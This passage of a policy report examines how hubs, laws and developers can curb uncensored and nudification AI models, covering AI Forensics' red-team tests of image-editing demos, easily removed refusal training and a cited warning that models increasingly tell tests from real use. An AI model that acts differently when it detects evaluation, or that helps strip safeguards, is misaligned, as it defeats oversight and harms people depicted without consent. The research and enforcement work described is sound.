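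Thakur and Khoury also tested the method on ten public models, and it correctly identified three as relatives of LLaMA-2 and seven as unrelated. Seven unrelated models are too few to establish how often the method would wrongly identify an unrelated model as a relative. Even if it did so 35% of the time, it would classify all seven correctly in about one test in twenty (0.65⁷ is about 0.05).

If one comparison in a thousand gave a false match, checking a deleted model against a hub of 2.9 million models would flag about 2,900 unrelated ones. The method only works on models with compatible structures, so it would need fewer comparisons. With 10,000 compatible models, there would be about ten false matches, few enough for a person to check.

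*modelDNA* is designed above all to avoid false accusations, so it uses strict cut-offs and gives no verdict in doubtful cases. It reads only a sample of each model's weights, which helps because a full model can exceed a terabyte. It can also work out how much of each parent went into a merged model. Suppose two weights are 2 and 4 in one parent, 6 and 0 in the other, and 3 and 3 in the merged model. A mixture of 75% of the first parent and 25% of the second gives exactly the merged values. With thousands of sampled weights, the tool searches for the mixture that comes closest overall.

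Ancestry doesn't show that a model is harmful, however. An uncensored version of GLM-5.3 is related to the original and to every lawful model built from it. To enforce a takedown, a hub would need to recognise copies of the uncensored version without flagging the lawful models, which is harder than detecting whether two models are related. Someone who makes another uncensored version directly from the public model, or trains a new adapter on photographs of the same woman, hasn't copied what was deleted.

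A hub sometimes has to detect what a model can do. This is especially difficult for models trained on child abuse images, because generating a test picture could be a crime and the uploader may have hidden the words that trigger such pictures. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) proposes examining the model's weights and internal processing without producing any images. It leaves controlled experiments to future work, so nobody yet knows how well this would work.

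### Acting on copiers, archives and index sites

A few hundred accounts hold most of the known copies, so a hub could act against those accounts without finding thousands of uploaders. But the accounts also carry lawful models. Uncensored models made up 6% of the output of the third-largest copier in 10a Labs' count, so suspending that account would remove about 16 other models for every uncensored one. Deleting the archive of 9,982 files that Wang and colleagues described would remove about 26 other files for each one they identified as harmful.

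These ratios overstate the damage somewhat. Some of the other files may be harmful ones that the studies missed, and anyone with the original can remake a lost quantised copy. Still, deleting only the matching files would do less damage than deleting the account, and it would need only a list of hashes.

Large copiers might cooperate with removals, though archivists who set out to save banned models have no reason to. The largest copier takes requests from users, so it could check each request against a list of removed models before making a copy. Tencent asked researchers for a similar list so that it could keep malicious packages off its PyPI mirror.

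Suspending an account removes little harmless material when the account hosts almost only harmful models. In June 2026, the publication Transformer found one Hugging Face user with more than a dozen adapters for making nude pictures of people in and around politics. A suspended user can open another free account, but has to upload everything again and loses the old account's followers and incoming links.

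An index site is harder to act against because it usually runs on someone else's server. A hub can break the index's links by deleting the files they point to, and a search engine can stop listing the site. But the index is small enough to copy easily. At one kilobyte per entry, the 8,318 entries in Wang and colleagues' study would take up about 8 megabytes.

An index of models stays useful only if somebody keeps replacing its broken links. It needs a maintainer, as a booter does, so it might be easier to stop than the models it lists. The closest evidence comes from Hack Forums. In Collier and colleagues' study, the longest fall in attacks came after the forum closed the section that advertised booters. Judging by the block on The Pirate Bay, closing one index while others stay open would probably achieve less.

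### Checking demos and paid services

Shutting down a demo cuts off everyone who uses it, much as seizing a booter does. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, examined how far Hugging Face and its users control the platform's demos, which are called Spaces. On 25 June 2026, Bouchaud and Semenzin collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 types of task. They used a language model, GLM-5.2, to read the code of the Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3% of the nearly 500 Spaces they audited checked the output, and none checked users' prompts or images.

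A review of the code can miss some safeguards, because a Space may pass requests to an outside service that has its own filters. Missing filters would matter little if the underlying models couldn't produce explicit pictures, so the researchers tested the models behind nine leading image-editing Spaces. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and requested a version with the same person topless. Seven produced it. The researchers didn't try to trick the other two, so the test doesn't show that those two were safe.

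To find out what people want from image-editing demos, researchers published Spaces that recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests, of which 73% were sexual. Most of the sexual requests, about 650, were to undress or sexualise the person in the picture, and about 50 targeted a child. Only 3.6% of all the requests involved a recognisable person, so a rule against celebrity deepfakes would miss nearly all of them.

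The 73% may not be a lower bound, although Bouchaud and Semenzin call it one because they didn't advertise the Spaces as sexual. They deliberately didn't record who sent each request, so they can't rule out that a few persistent people raised the share by trying again in different words after seeing an error message.

In August AI Forensics built a system that finds such Spaces automatically. Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026), in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, explain that a nude picture isn't enough to establish abuse, because people also make sexual images lawfully. Their system separately checks whether the result is sexual and whether its face matches the one in the submitted picture. If both are true, the Space can undress a real person.

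The system needs to send requests to Spaces automatically. Of the 55 most popular image-editing Spaces, 83% (about 46) use Gradio, a framework that normally allows this. The prototype found several Spaces that could undress people in photographs, but Bouchaud and Faddoul give no error rates. They acknowledge that it would miss some sexualised pictures of clothed people, as well as demos that generate a celebrity's likeness without a submitted photograph. A developer might also recognise the test request and refuse only that one.

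Hugging Face's response is known only from press accounts. WIRED initially reported that the company hadn't answered its questions, but that some pages promoting nudification services disappeared after WIRED contacted the company. Two days later, Senator Hassan's letter cited WIRED as reporting that the company had acknowledged a "gap" in some developers' safeguards and was working on it.

Hugging Face reportedly says it can't filter the whole platform. Bouchaud disagrees, saying it could easily filter what goes into and comes out of a Space, according to Europa Press' *Hugging Face apenas frena los 'deepfakes' que desnudan a mujeres y menores* (2026). Spaces run code that their developers wrote, so one filter may not fit them all, but Hugging Face could regularly test popular Spaces from the outside, as the prototype does, and suspend those that fail until their developers add a filter.

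In the Joint Economic Committee letter, Hassan asked whether the company had tried either kind of filtering and what had prevented it. She also asked when it would close the gap and how victims can report a tool used against them. She set a deadline of 20 August, but no answer seems to be public. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's children's commissioner referred the findings to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom, and the police service for reporting illegal content, Pharos.

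Adding filters would do less harm to lawful users than removing every Space that fails the test. Most of the models that undressed the test picture were advertised as general image editors, and 27% of the requests in the experiment were for ordinary jobs such as removing a background. Users blocked by a filter can still download and run the model if they have a suitable computer, or pay nudification websites, some of which charge a few cents per picture. AI Forensics hasn't measured how many would do so.

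A company that sells access to models can immediately withdraw one from its catalogue. OpenRouter, where Sokhansanj found almost no uncensored models, may already keep most of them out. Paid services also depend on payment companies, which can influence them as Civitai's card processor did.

### What the laws cover

The new laws on sexual deepfakes mostly concern pictures and the services that make them. Their effect on a model file is less direct.

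| Law | Status | Main target | Does it cover model files? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Removal duty in force since 19 May 2026 | Intimate pictures and videos | No |
| EU ban on nudification systems | Due to apply from 2 December 2026 | AI systems offered in the EU | Probably not files on their own |
| UK ban on supplying nudification tools | Passed, but not yet in force in June 2026 | Tools for making intimate pictures | Probably |

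Under the Take It Down Act, a platform that mainly carries material from its users must remove an intimate picture within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted, and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The subscription site Fanvue goes further in its *New Policy* (2026), published eight days before the duty began, by promising reasonable steps against substantially similar copies and re-uploads.

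The 48-hour rule doesn't apply to a model's weights, because they aren't pictures. If Hugging Face counts as a covered platform, a woman could require it to remove sexual sample pictures of her from a model's page, but not to remove the model that made them. Anyone with the model could still make new pictures that match none of the removed ones. In June 2026, Transformer reported that neither the US nor Britain had an explicit ban in force on distributing tools for making such pictures.

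The EU ban comes closer. Bouchaud and Semenzin say it covers AI systems designed to make sexual images without consent, and systems without reasonable safeguards against this. The European Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026, but at the end of July the Council of the EU still had to formally adopt the package. Stan (2026) points out in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that the tools don't need to be apps, because people can find them on Hugging Face.

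That gap is probably narrower for demos than for files. The EU's AI Act treats a model as one component of a system, and a system also needs something like an interface. A demo hosted on a Hugging Face Space has an interface, so the ban could cover it even if its developer calls it a general image editor. An adapter offered only as a download is less clearly a system. Open-source systems are not exempt from the Act's prohibitions. If a Space's developer is anonymous or outside the EU, regulators may have to press Hugging Face instead, through its separate duty to act on notices of illegal content.

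The UK ban targets the supply of the tools themselves. British lawmakers have also approved an offence for tools made or adapted to generate child abuse images, and its definition includes information in electronic form, which is broad enough to cover a model file. The offence would be harder to apply to a general-purpose model that can be misused, because prosecutors would have to show that somebody made or adapted it to generate such images.

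None of the three laws deals with uncensored language models that help with hacking. For those, a hub's own rules matter more.

### Wrongful and uneven removal

Stronger enforcement will remove some models that should have stayed. Exact hash matching can't mistake one model for another, but if the original decision was wrong, every exact copy will be wrongly removed too, and a shared list would spread the mistake to every hub. The list would therefore need a way to withdraw entries after an appeal. PyPI's reversible quarantine is a useful precedent.

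Some disputed models have lawful uses. 404 Media gave the example of models of Vladimir Putin, which people might use for political satire. An uncensored language model can help a security team test its own defences, and researchers need harmful models to build and test detectors. A hub could let approved people download such a model while hiding it from everyone else. But one person with access can still publish the weights, as happened with LLaMA.

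Deleting a model's page also removes information that researchers could use to find copies of the model. Researchers could search for Civitai's deleted models only because Wagner and Cetinic had saved the models' names, addresses and hashes. A hub that kept each deleted model's hash, upload date and download count could help researchers measure how many come back without keeping the weights available.

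In 2025 Hugging Face removed only some of the models that Transformer had reported. A year later the site still hosted dozens that named real people, according to Benjamin Shultz of the American Sunlight Project, which studies online deception. He told WIRED that their sample pictures were now suggestive instead of nude, probably because uploaders had learned what might attract moderators. If so, removing only the obvious cases makes the rest harder for both moderators and users to find.

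Deleting an account can also create a security problem. In 2025, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks showed that anyone could register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account and upload a new model at the old address. Software that fetched the original model by name would then download the new one. The researchers used this method to run their own code within Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. A hub can prevent such attacks by never reissuing the names of banned accounts.

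### Safeguards before release

If nobody can recall a published model, perhaps only safeguards added before release can work. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, has called on AI developers to build safeguards into their systems. A developer can leave sexual images or hacking material out of the training data, or withhold the weights altogether. Training a finished model to refuse harmful requests is a weaker safeguard because others can easily undo it.

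Filtering training data can fall short, as it did with Stable Diffusion. Its developer, Stability AI, filtered sexual images from the training data for version 2.0 in 2022, but many hobbyists disliked the results and kept using version 1.5, which was already on their computers. They could also use adapters to teach a filtered model new subjects. Filtering probably works better for abilities that take a lot of data and computing power to restore than for the ability to draw a particular woman's face, which can be restored with about 20 photographs.

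Developers also have to recognise a danger before they release the model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often distinguish a test from real use. Safeguards built into new models also don't affect models that are already public.

Removing a model can be worthwhile even if some copies survive. Experts the Oversight Board consulted about a sexual deepfake said that victims benefit most from rapid removal and from ways to flag content without the victim having to report it. Their advice concerned pictures, but a model should also produce fewer pictures if fewer people can find it. Maiberg, a reporter, called Civitai's ban a major blow to the people making nonconsensual pornography, but expected them to recover. Someone acting on impulse may give up if the first search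 finds nothing, although a determined user may need only one surviving link.
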